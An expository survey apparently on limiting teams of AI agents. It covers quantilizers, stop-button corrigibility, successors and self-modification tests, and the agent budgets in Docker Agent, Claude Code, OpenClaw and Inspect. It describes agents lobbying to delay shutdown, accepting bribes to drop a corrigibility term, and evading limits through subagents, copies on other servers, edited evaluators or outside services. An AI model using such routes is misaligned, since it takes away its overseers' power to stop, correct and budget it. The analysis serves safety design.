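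Taylor compares the two methods in a game where the AI picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base distribution is uniform and $q$ is one eighth. If the AI quantilizes each number separately, both are above 0.875. Such pairs make up only 1/64 of all pairs, so a harm that occurs only among them becomes 64 times as likely. If the AI quantilizes the pair as a whole, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no harm becomes more than eight times as likely. However, the average score is lower, about 1.67 instead of 1.88.

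Joint choice is also harder to compute, but the number of plans doesn't explain why. Five agents with 1,000 options each have $10^{15}$ joint plans, but a quantilizer doesn't have to list them. It can approximate $q = 0.1$ by drawing a modest number of plans from the base distribution, scoring them, and picking at random from the best tenth.

Scoring is harder, because someone has to predict how all the actions will interact before any agent has acted. Agents also learn as they work, so a full plan has to specify what each of them would do in every situation it might meet. A lead agent that could do all this would need subagents much less. Matching the selection strength of five separate 0.1-quantilizers also requires a joint $q$ of $10^{-5}$, which takes at least 100,000 sampled plans.

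Developers already use best-of-$n$, which is closely related to quantilizing. It draws $n$ samples from a model and picks the one with the highest score. An action $a$ can be picked only if it is among the samples, which happens with probability at most $n \cdot p(a)$. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

Two papers give evidence that strong selection of this kind backfires when the score is flawed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of methods, the true quality of the output inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions to choose from. In one setting, always taking the top-scored candidate led to safety violations in 7.8% of cases, and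 choosing randomly with a preference for high scores reduced this to 5.2%. Making that preference very weak lost most of the gain.

Without selection, however, the rate of violations was 10.3%. The bound would have allowed selection among 75 candidates to make violations up to 75 times as likely in a single decision, but they became rarer, presumably because the scores took safety into account. A weak bound therefore means that the designers have to rely on the score being good, but it does not show that a group is dangerous.

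### Bits of selection

In 2021 a writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits. Roughly, a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ achieves as much as an optimizer whose entire strategy must fit in $n$ bits, give or take a constant.

The argument has two halves. First, there are only about $2^n$ strategies of $n$ bits, so if the base distribution gives short strategies enough weight, the best of them has a base probability of around $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer with a $q$ slightly below that does at least as well. Second, a fixed random-number program can draw a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. One of the first $2^n$ or so will very probably be in the top $2^{-n}$ of that distribution, and an optimizer can specify it by its position on the list,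 which takes about $n$ bits.

The writer considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already looked at restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it. That seems too quick, because what an AI can do with a limited output depends on what that output selects from. A commenter replied with the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from people who steer it with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts is like an AI that outputs two bits, but these two bits only choose between human attempts. If the base distribution were random motor signals instead, nearly every action would leave the robot twitching on the floor, and $q$ would have to be tiny for the robot to do anything useful.

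The equivalence does suggest a unit. A decision with fraction $q$ uses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, and for decisions with fractions $q_1, \dots, q_N$ the total is

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}, \qquad \text{with a worst-case factor of } 2^{B}.$$

Each pump agent uses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of selection, so the five together use 16.6 bits, and $2^{16.6}$ is about 100,000. The joint choice uses 3.3 bits in total. A flood with a base probability of $10^{-10}$ corresponds to 33.2 bits. Subtracting the bits of selection gives the same results as before, $2^{-16.6} \approx 10^{-5}$ for the separate choices and $2^{-29.9} \approx 10^{-9}$ for the joint choice. The group can make the flood certain only if it has at least 33.2 bits.

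For harms that require a combination of choices, bits are a better unit than the number of decisions. Five choices from the top tenth have the same worst-case factor as one choice from the top hundred-thousandth. Both use 16.6 bits, even though one case involves five decisions and the other involves one. An agent that samples directly from the base distribution uses no bits, however many decisions it makes.

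That last property is a flaw when harms add up across decisions. A thousand imitated trades do a thousand times the damage of one while using no bits. A limit on a group therefore needs both a decision count, for harms that a single decision can cause, and a bit total, for harms that take several decisions.

Bits can also form a split budget. If the five pump agents share 3.3 bits equally, each has 0.66 bits and picks from the top 63% of its actions. The worst-case factor for the group is then ten, the same as with a joint choice, and nobody has to score joint plans. The drawback is a loss of performance, which grows with the group. Suppose a hundred agents each pick a number between 0 and 1 and the group scores the sum:

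| How the agents choose | Average score | Bits used by the group | Worst-case factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imitate the base distribution | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Each picks from its own top 10% | 95 | 332 | $10^{100}$ |
| One choice from the top 10% of joint plans | about 55 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Each picks from its own top 97.7% | about 51 | 3.3 | 10 |

Treating the hundred agents as one removes most of the group's gain from choosing well, and splitting the budget removes nearly all of it. Designers who want a score of 95 have to give up the strict guarantee or show that the harms they fear do not depend on combinations of the agents' choices.

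### Kosoy's extension to sequences

Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) builds on her earlier extension of quantilizing to sequences of decisions. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action sets the probabilities for the next state. The extension avoids the factor of $(1/q)^N$ by assuming that every state has some unknown, non-negative penalty and that the total penalty is the sum of these over time, with later ones counting for less.

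Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time, weighted in the same way, that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\sigma$ be a trusted reference policy, such as a human's. The worst case is that all the penalty is on the state that $\pi$ visits most often relative to $\sigma$. Kosoy's agent picks the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s) R(s) - \eta \, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

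where $R(s)$ is the reward in a state and $\eta$ is the weight on costs. If the ratio is at most ten and humans spend a thousandth of their time in some state, the agent spends at most a hundredth there, no matter how many decisions it makes. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the exact policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

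The assumption fits the pumps well if the designers model them together. In this framework, treating the agents as one means giving them a common state. Five pumps that are each on or off have 32 joint states, and the combined agent can visit the "all off" state at most ten times as often as humans do. If each agent instead has its own model with only the states "on" and "off", no state represents the flood, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

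The common state has to record every combination that might matter. To cover Taylor's trading AI, it would have to include the file, which has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions after a million trades. A polynomial-time algorithm doesn't help then, because the problem itself is too big to write down.

### A safe base, and a single decision

All these bounds are multiples of the cost under the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For a group, the distribution has to be safe when the whole group acts on it. One human trader acting normally usually can't crash a market, but ten thousand agents that imitate her and read the same news on the same morning perhaps could, without using any bits of selection.

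Multiplying the operators' individual probabilities together also gives the wrong base probability for the group. Human operators talk to each other, so they might never switch off all five pumps, or they might all schedule maintenance for the same night because of a public holiday. A base distribution for five agents would ideally come from watching teams of five people. For thousands of agents, it would need records of thousands of people working together on the same task, which are hard to find.

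Language models learn from human writing, but using one as the source gives very weak guarantees. Ryan Carey, commenting on models like GPT-3, agreed that they can be modelled as quantilizers, but with a very low $q$, equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. If a human would write a given prompt once in a billion texts, the prompt alone accounts for about 30 bits of selection. In an agent tree, parents write the prompts for their subagents, so a count that starts when a subagent begins work misses the selection that went into its prompt.

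There is also no settled definition of a single decision for a language model. It could be a token, a tool call, or a whole task. An agent that picks each of 1,000 tokens from the top half of its options has a worst-case factor of $2^{1000}$ if each token is a decision, while an agent that makes one choice from the top half of complete answers has a factor of two.

Measuring in bits makes this easier in one respect. If designers have a trusted model to serve as the base, they can calculate the probability of an agent's transcript (the record of its reasoning, actions and results) under both that model and the agent's own. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is a sum over tokens, so it doesn't depend on how they divide the transcript into decisions. But a guarantee requires a cap on this ratio for every set of transcripts the group could produce, not just a measurement of the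 set it did produce.

Quantilizers are also still mostly theory. The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appeared, describes them more as a tool for exploring problems than as a design anyone could build. A writer on risk-averse AI, in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

Even with a trained quantilizer, someone outside the agent would have to keep the count. A harness can record that it drew ten samples and kept the best. But if the agent generates a thousand drafts internally and sends only its favourite, it may have used about ten bits of selection, while the harness records only one action.

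## Subagents and changed copies: the stop button and limits on self-modification

A stop button can fail to cover a subagent, just as Armstrong's impact penalty failed to cover the second robot. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, studied this in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory builds ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each time step. It gets 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one, so it starts with petrol. People in the simulation come to dislike petrol cars, and after six steps they press a button to stop production. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for every petrol car.

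The agent can foresee the press, and it can delay it by building one car fewer and lobbying instead. Without a safety measure, it does. Holtman's remedy is a one-off payment at the moment when people press the button:

$$f_c = V_N - V_S,$$

where $V_N$ is what the agent would have earned from then on without the press, and $V_S$ is what it will earn after it. The agent gets the same total either way, so it stops lobbying. This makes it corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist people who are entitled to correct it or switch it off. As a side effect, it plans much as if nobody would ever press the button.

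### The second assembly line

Holtman then lets the agent build a second line that makes only petrol cars, with a subagent in charge. The subagent can be one of two kinds, which cost the same. One kind stops when the main agent sends a signal. The other can't process signals and keeps building petrol cars whatever happens.

| Version of the agent | Which subagent it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
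| No payment | stoppable | yes, to delay the button |
| Full payment | either one | no |
| Full payment, plus a penalty for losing the ability to comply | stoppable | no |
| 90% of the payment | stoppable | a little |

The agent without the payment builds the stoppable line because, with an unstoppable one, it would lose 20 in every step after the press. It sends the stop signal one step before the press, because the signal takes a step to arrive. The agent with the full payment has no such incentive, so it might build either line.

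Before the button is pressed, the third version incurs a penalty of 10,000 if an agent with the after-button rewards could no longer earn at least 5 in total. An unstoppable line loses 20 per step and the main line can earn only 10 from electric cars, so the agent avoids building an unstoppable line. The fourth version gets slightly less than full compensation, so it still gives some weight to what happens after the press. This is enough to make it choose the stoppable line, but also to make it lobby.

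None of the four would make a subagent stoppable if that subagent built only petrol engines. The rewards after the button is pressed count finished cars, so the engines don't lower the agent's reward. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a corrigible agent, including the one missing here, that it builds subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Holtman relies on the agent's ordinary prudence to fill this gap. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know what it will need next month, so it benefits from building subagents that it can stop and redirect. This seems a weak safeguard, because the agent can stop the engine line but has no reason to do so when people press the button, unless it has a better use for the parts.

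He also considers a penalty for every unstoppable subagent that the agent created, which would require a definition of "subagent" with few loopholes. His example of a hard case is a club, subsidised by the agent, where people build petrol engines for fun. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably stop paying, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must intervene if the members carry on with their own money.

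Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for defining "stop". It could mean reducing motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This common-ownership test would not apply to the club, or to any subagent that the agent had given away.

### Do copies inherit the stop button?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. He notes that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues use the term, is broader because it must also persist as the agent creates subagents and modifies itself.

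Thornley grants that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents, but he has argued that copying makes the problem easier. Anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and an exact copy has the same attitude to shutdown as the original. To create a capable subagent that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change those numbers in just the right way, which would probably take a training run. The agent would then face its own alignment problem, since the new subagent might not do what the agent wants.

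People could also watch for such training runs more easily than for every possible kind of resistance to shutdown. The agents that Thornley hopes to train would not give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, so they would not give up anything to hide an attempt either.

One gap in the argument is that a copy inherits the disposition to obey the button but not the connection to it. If the button sends a signal to one process, a copy on another server never receives it. Thornley himself lists copying to new servers among the ways an agent could prevent its shutdown.

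The other gap is that agents can change a great deal about a subagent without touching its weights. In *L3M*, every agent has a persona made up of three text files, which contain its instructions, personality and lasting memories. The agent works from its own copy of these files and may edit that copy freely. It can also write new tools, and small programs called hooks that control which incoming events reach the model. A parent can instruct a subagent with identical weights to finish its task before reading any messages, and that subagent may react to a stop request quite differently from its parent.

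Thornley's argument still works if training makes an agent's attitude to shutdown stay the same whatever instructions it receives. That is a much stronger requirement than exact copying, and designers would have to test it. His point about detection is also weaker, because editing a text file looks like ordinary work. The edit leaves a trace, at least in *L3M*, which stores all these files in Git, a system that records every version.

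A harness can avoid depending on the subagent's attitude. When *L3M* retires an agent, it first retires every agent below it in the tree, starting with the deepest. It then deletes the agent's permissions so that nothing can run as that agent again. This works equally well for exact and altered copies, as long as they run inside the harness.

### What a ban on self-modification would cover

Suppose a rule forbids an agent to change its own weights or code. The agent copies its weights to another machine, trains the copy, hands over its task and exits. Its own weights and code are unchanged, so if the changed copy does not count as the same agent, the agent has complied with the rule while doing what the rule was supposed to prevent.

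One of Holtman's simulations shows how this could happen even under a strong penalty. A creature called the Bribal Cat offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction $f_c$. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor goes back to lobbying. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the agent's reward function. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

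But the penalty applies only to the reward function inside the agent's own core, and Holtman's model treats subagents as part of the rest of the world. If the Cat asked for a second agent without $f_c$ and left the first one unchanged, the penalty would not apply.

Holtman warns that a very high penalty might also lead the agent to divert large resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. The agent would also be easy to extort, because someone could get two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

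The obvious fix is to count the group as the unit, so that building a changed successor is self-modification. The rule then has to specify which changes count, and there are at least five candidates:

| What changes | Example | Ordinary work that a ban would block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | an agent trains a copy of itself on its past work | training a small model that a customer asked for, if the agent then uses it |
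| Instructions | a parent writes a new prompt for a subagent | nearly all delegation, since each subtask needs its own prompt |
| Tools | an agent writes a program and adds it to its tools | automating a repetitive search |
| Memory | an agent saves notes for later sessions | any project too long for one context window |
| Membership | an agent starts, retires or recruits another | working in parallel, or replacing a subagent that crashed |

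A ban on all five would rule out most of what people use agents for. Bans on single items vary a lot in how much they limit agents. *L3M* reports a test on 37 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5, where each agent had three attempts at a task. Agents without a command line solved 27.0% of the tasks when they could write their own tool programs and 24.3% when they could not load such programs, a difference of one task. Agents with a command line, which lets them write and run almost any script, solved 41.7%. A ban on new tools would therefore reduce performance only slightly if it covered just formally registered tools, but substantially if it covered every script.

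An alternative is to allow most changes and protect the few things that must not change, such as the stop mechanism, the permissions and the tests that decide whether a change is good. The tests are included because, as *L3M* explains, an agent that can edit the evaluator, or weaken the statement of a theorem it is supposed to satisfy, can raise its score without improving anything. *L3M* therefore has a separate party hold the evaluation criteria. If a group of cooperating processes counts as one agent, that party has to be outside the group, since a subagent is a poor judge of a parent that writes its instructions.

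### Trust along a line of successors

Another way to limit changes is to let an agent build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked when an agent could approve a successor much like itself, which would then approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal.

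Suppose this agent wants a successor that also acts only on proofs. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face unforeseen situations. So it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of mathematics, the agent must trust that system's proofs while reasoning within the system.

Löb's theorem rules this out. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", then it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. So no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

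It can, however, show that a weaker system's proofs can be trusted. Let system 0 be ordinary arithmetic, let system 1 add the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, let system 2 add the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 3 can approve a successor that uses system 2, which can approve one that uses system 1, which can approve one that uses system 0. Each successor is mathematically weaker than the agent that built it, and the line ends after three successors because the last one can't approve a successor on this basis.

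This descending chain of trust limits how long a line of successors can be but not how many successors there are. Approving one successor does not use up any of the agent's mathematical strength, so an agent with system 3 can build as many successors with system 2 as it has resources for. If each agent that can approve successors builds ten of them, the tree has

$$10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}110 \text{ successors.}$$

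The chain therefore works like a cap on depth without a shared budget. Even a correct proof that each successor will stay within its own limit would not bound what all 1,110 do together.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw the chain as an obstacle to overcome, because it would make an AI weaker with every upgrade. They found technical ways around it for agents that reason by proof, but left the main problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct probabilistic agents, and they sketch basic results for agents that maximize expected utility. Current language-model agents don't prove anything before they start a subagent, so the theorem does not limit their lines of successors either.

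### One error allowance for many branches

Another reason Yudkowsky preferred proofs is that a self-modifying AI may change itself very many times. He argued that no change should add a significant independent chance of catastrophe. If all the proofs depend on the same axioms, and those axioms have a 5% chance of being false, the risk from this source is 5% after one change and still 5% after a thousand. With statistical tests, each change brings a new chance of error.

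The same is true of separate copies. Suppose that an agent splits into ten branches, each of which develops on its own, and each branch may run a 5% risk of accepting a harmful change. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one branch accepts a harmful change is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If the branches always fail together, the chance is only 5%, but that is not necessarily safer, because all ten then become harmful at once. Separate allowances also let an agent that wants a particular harmful change accepted submit it to ten copies, each with a fresh test, and continue with whichever copy accepts it.

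A statistical Gödel machine has a single allowance for all its changes. The original design, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It may even change its own goal if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standards of the old one. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

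The test compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh data. Before it starts, the system reserves an error level $\alpha_k$ for the $k$-th attempt, and the levels of all attempts may add up to no more than a fixed total $\delta$. One possible schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta$ = 5%, the first attempt has an error level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however long the process goes on. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is then at most $\delta$. The proof adds up the error levels, so the attempts need not be independent, but each test must be valid on its own.

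Failed attempts also use up the allowance. In a small demonstration, the system proposed two changes to an image classifier. The first raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the system accepted it. In testing, the second corrected 401 errors but introduced 405 new ones, so the system rejected it. Both attempts counted, which left about 1.7% of the original 5%. If rejected proposals didn't count, an agent could keep resubmitting them until one passed by luck. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues insist that a restart must not reset the count.

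The proof is described for a single line of changes. Since it only adds up error levels, it should also apply to parallel branches if they all reserve their levels from one ledger. If ten branches test one change each, splitting a 5% total equally gives each branch 0.5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 4.9%.

A stricter test requires more data. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for one simple kind of test,

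$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the true improvement and $\beta$ is the chance of missing it. For a change that raises the success rate by ten percentage points, with a 90% chance of detecting it, this gives:

| Branches | Overall risk if each may run 5% | Each branch's share of a single 5% | Test cases per change with that share |
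|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | about 2,900 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | about 3,700 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.005% | about 4,400 |

A thousand branches that share one allowance need only about twice as much data per change as a single branch. This works much better than sharing bits of selection among quantilizers, where a group of a hundred lost nearly all its gain. But it depends on the data being available. When Wu and colleagues capped a test at 512 cases, the chance of accepting a small but real improvement was 29% at an error level of 5%, and under 5% at the level their schedule assigns to the tenth attempt.

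Their experiments give only modest support for a shared allowance. In simulated runs of 40 proposals each, separate 5% tests led to at least one mistaken acceptance in 3 to 4% of runs, and the shared allowance reduced this to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. The shared allowance also let fewer useful changes through, with 5.0 per run instead of 5.4 in one setting. In an experiment on numerical software, neither method made any mistakes, and separate tests used slightly fewer resources. These runs each followed a single line of random proposals, so they provide little evidence about many branches at once, or about an agent that looks for changes the test will wrongly accept.

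A lifetime allowance may also halt progress. Wu and colleagues show that if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of changes the system will ever accept is finite. Collecting stronger evidence in later tests can avoid this. Designers could also start a new allowance, but then the original guarantee no longer holds.

### L3M: permissions and computing for a whole tree

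*L3M* lets agents extend themselves and tries to ensure that no extension gives them more permissions. It does not test whether a change is an improvement. When an agent writes a new tool, the tool's code has to declare the access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The harness rejects code that uses undeclared access, and offers the tool to the agent only if the agent's permissions cover the declared access. For example, an agent that often looks for unfinished tasks in a folder can write a program that collects them, and the program can read only what the agent could already read.

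The designers wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. One theorem covers permissions across the whole agent tree. A human writes the first agent's permissions. No agent can add to its own, and the harness checks each new subagent's permissions against its parent's. The theorem says that every agent in the tree therefore stays within the first agent's permissions, with some exceptions:

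- Every agent has its own working branches and inbox, and its subagents may get access to these. The first agent's written permissions do not list them, so without this exception the theorem would already be false one level down.
- A grandparent can later give a grandchild something that the parent lacks. The grandchild is still within the first agent's permissions, but not within its parent's.
- The theorem no longer applies once a human grants an agent further permissions along the way.

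The proof concerns the permissions in the harness's ledger, but an agent with a special permission to run unrestricted commands could edit that ledger. *L3M* withholds this permission by default. The theorem also doesn't limit how many agents can hold the same permission. A thousand subagents could all be allowed to publish code to the same place without any of them exceeding what the first agent was allowed to do.

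Computing needs a different kind of limit because agents use it up. The loans that *L3M* lets parents make to their subagents consist of calls to the model, which it calls fuel. Suppose that a parent has a limit $L$ and makes loans $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in one batch, after which it has $a$ left. The theorem says that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + a \le L.$$

A proof for the whole run is harder because a subagent's loan goes back to its parent when the subagent retires. Suppose a subagent borrows 20 calls, uses them all and retires. If the harness credited the parent with the full 20, the parent could lend them again, and after five such rounds the subagents would have made 100 calls out of a loan of 20. The inequality would still hold for every batch, because it compares only the current loans with the limit and leaves out the calls that earlier subagents made. A proof has to show that every loan,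 return and update keeps the total of calls already made and calls still available within the original limit. *L3M* acknowledges that its budget theorem would need such an invariant to cover a whole run.

Permissions don't raise this problem, because reading a file does not use up the permission to read it. It is enough to compare each new grant with the permissions of the agent that issued it, because these comparisons together cover the whole tree. For fuel, the harness has to track everything the group has used, including what agents used before they retired.

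## Docker Agent, Claude Code and Inspect: shared and separate limits in current tools

The problem of limiting a whole family of processes arose in operating systems long before it arose with AI agents. On Linux, a process can copy itself with one request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the copy can do the same. Most older Linux limits apply to each process separately. If a process may use 60 seconds of processor time, each child inherits that limit, but its count starts at zero. A process and its ten children can therefore use 660 seconds in total without any of them exceeding the limit. The extreme case is a fork bomb, a program that does nothing but copy itself until the machine freezes.

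Control groups, added to Linux in 2008, apply limits to a set of processes. When an administrator places a process in a group, every process it then starts begins in the same group. The kernel adds up the processor time, memory and number of processes for the whole group. If the cap is 100 processes, the kernel stops a fork bomb from copying itself once the group has 100. Groups can contain smaller groups, which cannot exceed the limits of the group that contains them.

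The kernel applies this descent test before the new process can do anything. A process can't normally move itself to another group without permission, but it can use a program outside the group to act for it. For example, a process with access to Docker's container service can use it to start a container (a sealed-off environment for running programs). The new processes descend from the service, so the limits on the process that requested them don't apply, much as Armstrong's robot escaped its penalty.

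### The wrong unit for accounting

Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, argued that a process is the wrong unit for this kind of accounting. In the systems of the time, processes kept programs out of each other's memory, and the kernel also counted processor time by process. On a web server, memory protection and accounting need different boundaries. One process may serve thousands of clients, so a limit on the process can't restrain a single client that uses too much. Limiting each process doesn't cap a client's request either, because the request may use several processes.

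Their alternative was the resource container, an account for one activity, which the kernel charges no matter which process does the work. This also covers work that a shared server does for its clients. Suppose Alice and Bob both send queries to the same database. If the kernel charges the database, Alice can use any amount of processor time without it counting toward her own limit. With resource containers, the database switches between their accounts as it works, so the kernel charges Alice's account for her query and Bob's for his.

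Agent software also has shared servers, in the form of helper models. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, a model has to summarise it. Docker charges the summary to the agent whose conversation was summarised, even if a separate model writes it. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which covers agents that Anthropic hosts, describes a similar rule for advisors, which are models that an agent can consult. An advisor's cost comes out of the budget of the session that consulted it.

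Microsoft makes a similar argument to Banga and colleagues about the gateways that many companies use to control AI spending. A gateway passes requests to model providers and adds up the cost for each access key. But a run can use several keys and share them with other runs, so a key's total may not match the cost of a single run. Microsoft's tool TokenOps attaches an identifier for the run to every model call, so that all the run's calls count against one budget.

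An early version of TokenOps miscounted spending across processes. The test system ran a research agent and a summarizer in separate processes, with a $2 budget for the whole run. Each process kept its own counter, starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The developers fixed this with a single ledger that both agents read and update. Reading the ledger before every call requires a network request, so by default TokenOps reads a local copy and reports the true cost just after the call. This is faster, but agents running at the same time may act on an outdated balance.

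### Four tools compared

Docker Agent runs teams of agents that a developer describes in a configuration file. The Claude Agent SDK lets developers build the agent behind Claude Code into their own programs. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests AI models, including models working as agents.

The table shows the main limits in late 2026, according to Docker, Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* and UK AISI's *Setting Limits*.

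| Tool | What it counts | One agent or the tree? | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent, budget for the run | money, tokens, working time | the tree | none | the run stops |
| Docker Agent, named budget | money, tokens, working time | every agent that lists the name | none | the run stops |
| Claude Code and SDK | levels of subagents | the tree | 3 | agents on the lowest level can't start others |
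| Claude Code and SDK | subagents running at once | the tree | 20 | no new subagent until the number drops |
| Claude Agent SDK | money | the tree | none | no new subagents, background ones stop, and the query ends |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | money | the tree | none | the session pauses |
| OpenClaw | levels of subagents | the tree | 5 | agents on the lowest level can't start others |
| OpenClaw | active children | one agent | 5 | no new child until one finishes |
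| Inspect | tokens, turns, money, clock time | the tree | none | the test ends, and Inspect scores what there is |
| Inspect | messages | one conversation | none | the test ends, and Inspect scores what there is |

The spending limits in the table cover the whole tree of agents, except for Docker's named budgets, which cover only the agents that list them. None of these spending limits is on by default. The limits that are on by default restrict the tree's shape but not its total size.

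Claude Code normally caps the number of subagents running at once at twenty, but according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, there is no limit on how many Claude can start over a session. If each took three minutes, Claude could run 400 an hour. The cap doesn't apply in sessions that use the "ultracode" setting, and a subagent that finished earlier can start again without a check, which can push the number running above twenty. Agents that belong to a workflow or an agent team have separate limits.

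Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code adds an instruction not to start subagents unless someone asks. Anthropic notes that such an instruction only steers the model and advises developers to set limits too, because the software enforces those whatever Claude decides. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* recommends a budget for any agent in production, since neither spending nor the number of turns has a default cap.

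OpenClaw shows how much depends on who shares a limit. Besides the cap of five active children, it has a setting, eight by default, for how many subagents may run at once. One version of its documentation calls this a global cap. Another, apparently newer, applies it to each agent that starts subagents and states that a subagent's children don't use up the first agent's slots. If the cap is global, at most eight subagents can run at once. If each parent has its own eight slots, the limit of five active children is the stricter one, and with five levels the tree can have

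$$5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 = 3{,}905$$

active subagents. The number in the configuration file is eight in both versions.

When a user types the stop command in the main chat, OpenClaw cancels all descendants, so it treats the whole tree as one group for stopping. For counting, it treats each parent and its children as a separate group. Counting this way seems reasonable for avoiding overload from a single parent, but it is a weak limit on what the whole tree does.

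Docker lets the developer decide which agents share a budget by listing its name for each of them in a file. In its example, agents called root and researcher both list a budget named "shell-work", so together they can spend $0.03. The researcher also has its own one-minute time budget. A misspelled name causes an error instead of leaving the agent without a cap, but Docker doesn't require developers to list the same budget for two agents that work together. The budget for the run is safer in this respect because it covers every subagent automatically.

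### The same limit can mean different things

UK AISI's Inspect applies a message limit to each conversation separately, but a token limit to all the agents together. Suppose a tester allows 30 messages and 500,000 tokens, and the model under test starts four subagents, each in its own conversation. Each of the five conversations can reach 30 messages, for a total of 150, while the five agents share the 500,000 tokens. Two models with the same message limit may therefore do very different amounts of work if one of them delegates. Turns are better for comparing them because Inspect adds those up over the whole test.

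Inspect also handles nested token and message limits differently. A subagent's tokens count towards its own limit and every limit around it, so a high inner limit can't loosen the outer one. For messages, Inspect checks only the innermost limit. If code sets a limit of 50 messages and a section inside it removes that limit, no message limit applies in that section.

If two agents work side by side for ten minutes, Docker counts twenty minutes because it adds up the time each agent spends on its turns. Inspect's working limit counts ten because it subtracts waiting time from clock time. Docker's total is closer to a measure of how much work the group does, while Inspect's is closer to how long a person would have to watch. UK AISI warns that the working limit can miss programs that an agent leaves running in the background, and advises testers to set a limit on clock time as well.

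Adding up spending across agents requires a price for each model, but some models have no listed price. Docker counts these models as free and displays a warning. Agents running on a local model can therefore work indefinitely under a 50-cent cap unless the developer enters a price. Anthropic's hosted service does not start a session with a budget if any agent in it uses a model without a public price. Anthropic's rule is better for a limit that must hold.

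### When one subagent empties the pot

The main objection to a shared budget is that one subagent can use it up and stop others that are doing useful work. Suppose a lead agent has $10 and starts four subagents. Three of them need $1.50 each to finish, and the lead needs $1 to combine their reports, so the useful work costs $5.50. The fourth keeps repeating a search that can't succeed.

If each subagent spends 50 cents a minute, the three useful ones finish after three minutes, with $4 left in the shared budget. The fourth spends that over the next eight minutes, leaving the lead no money to write the answer. If the fourth spends $5 a minute, the budget runs out after about 92 seconds, when the other three are only half done. With a separate limit of $2 for each agent, the job would have succeeded.

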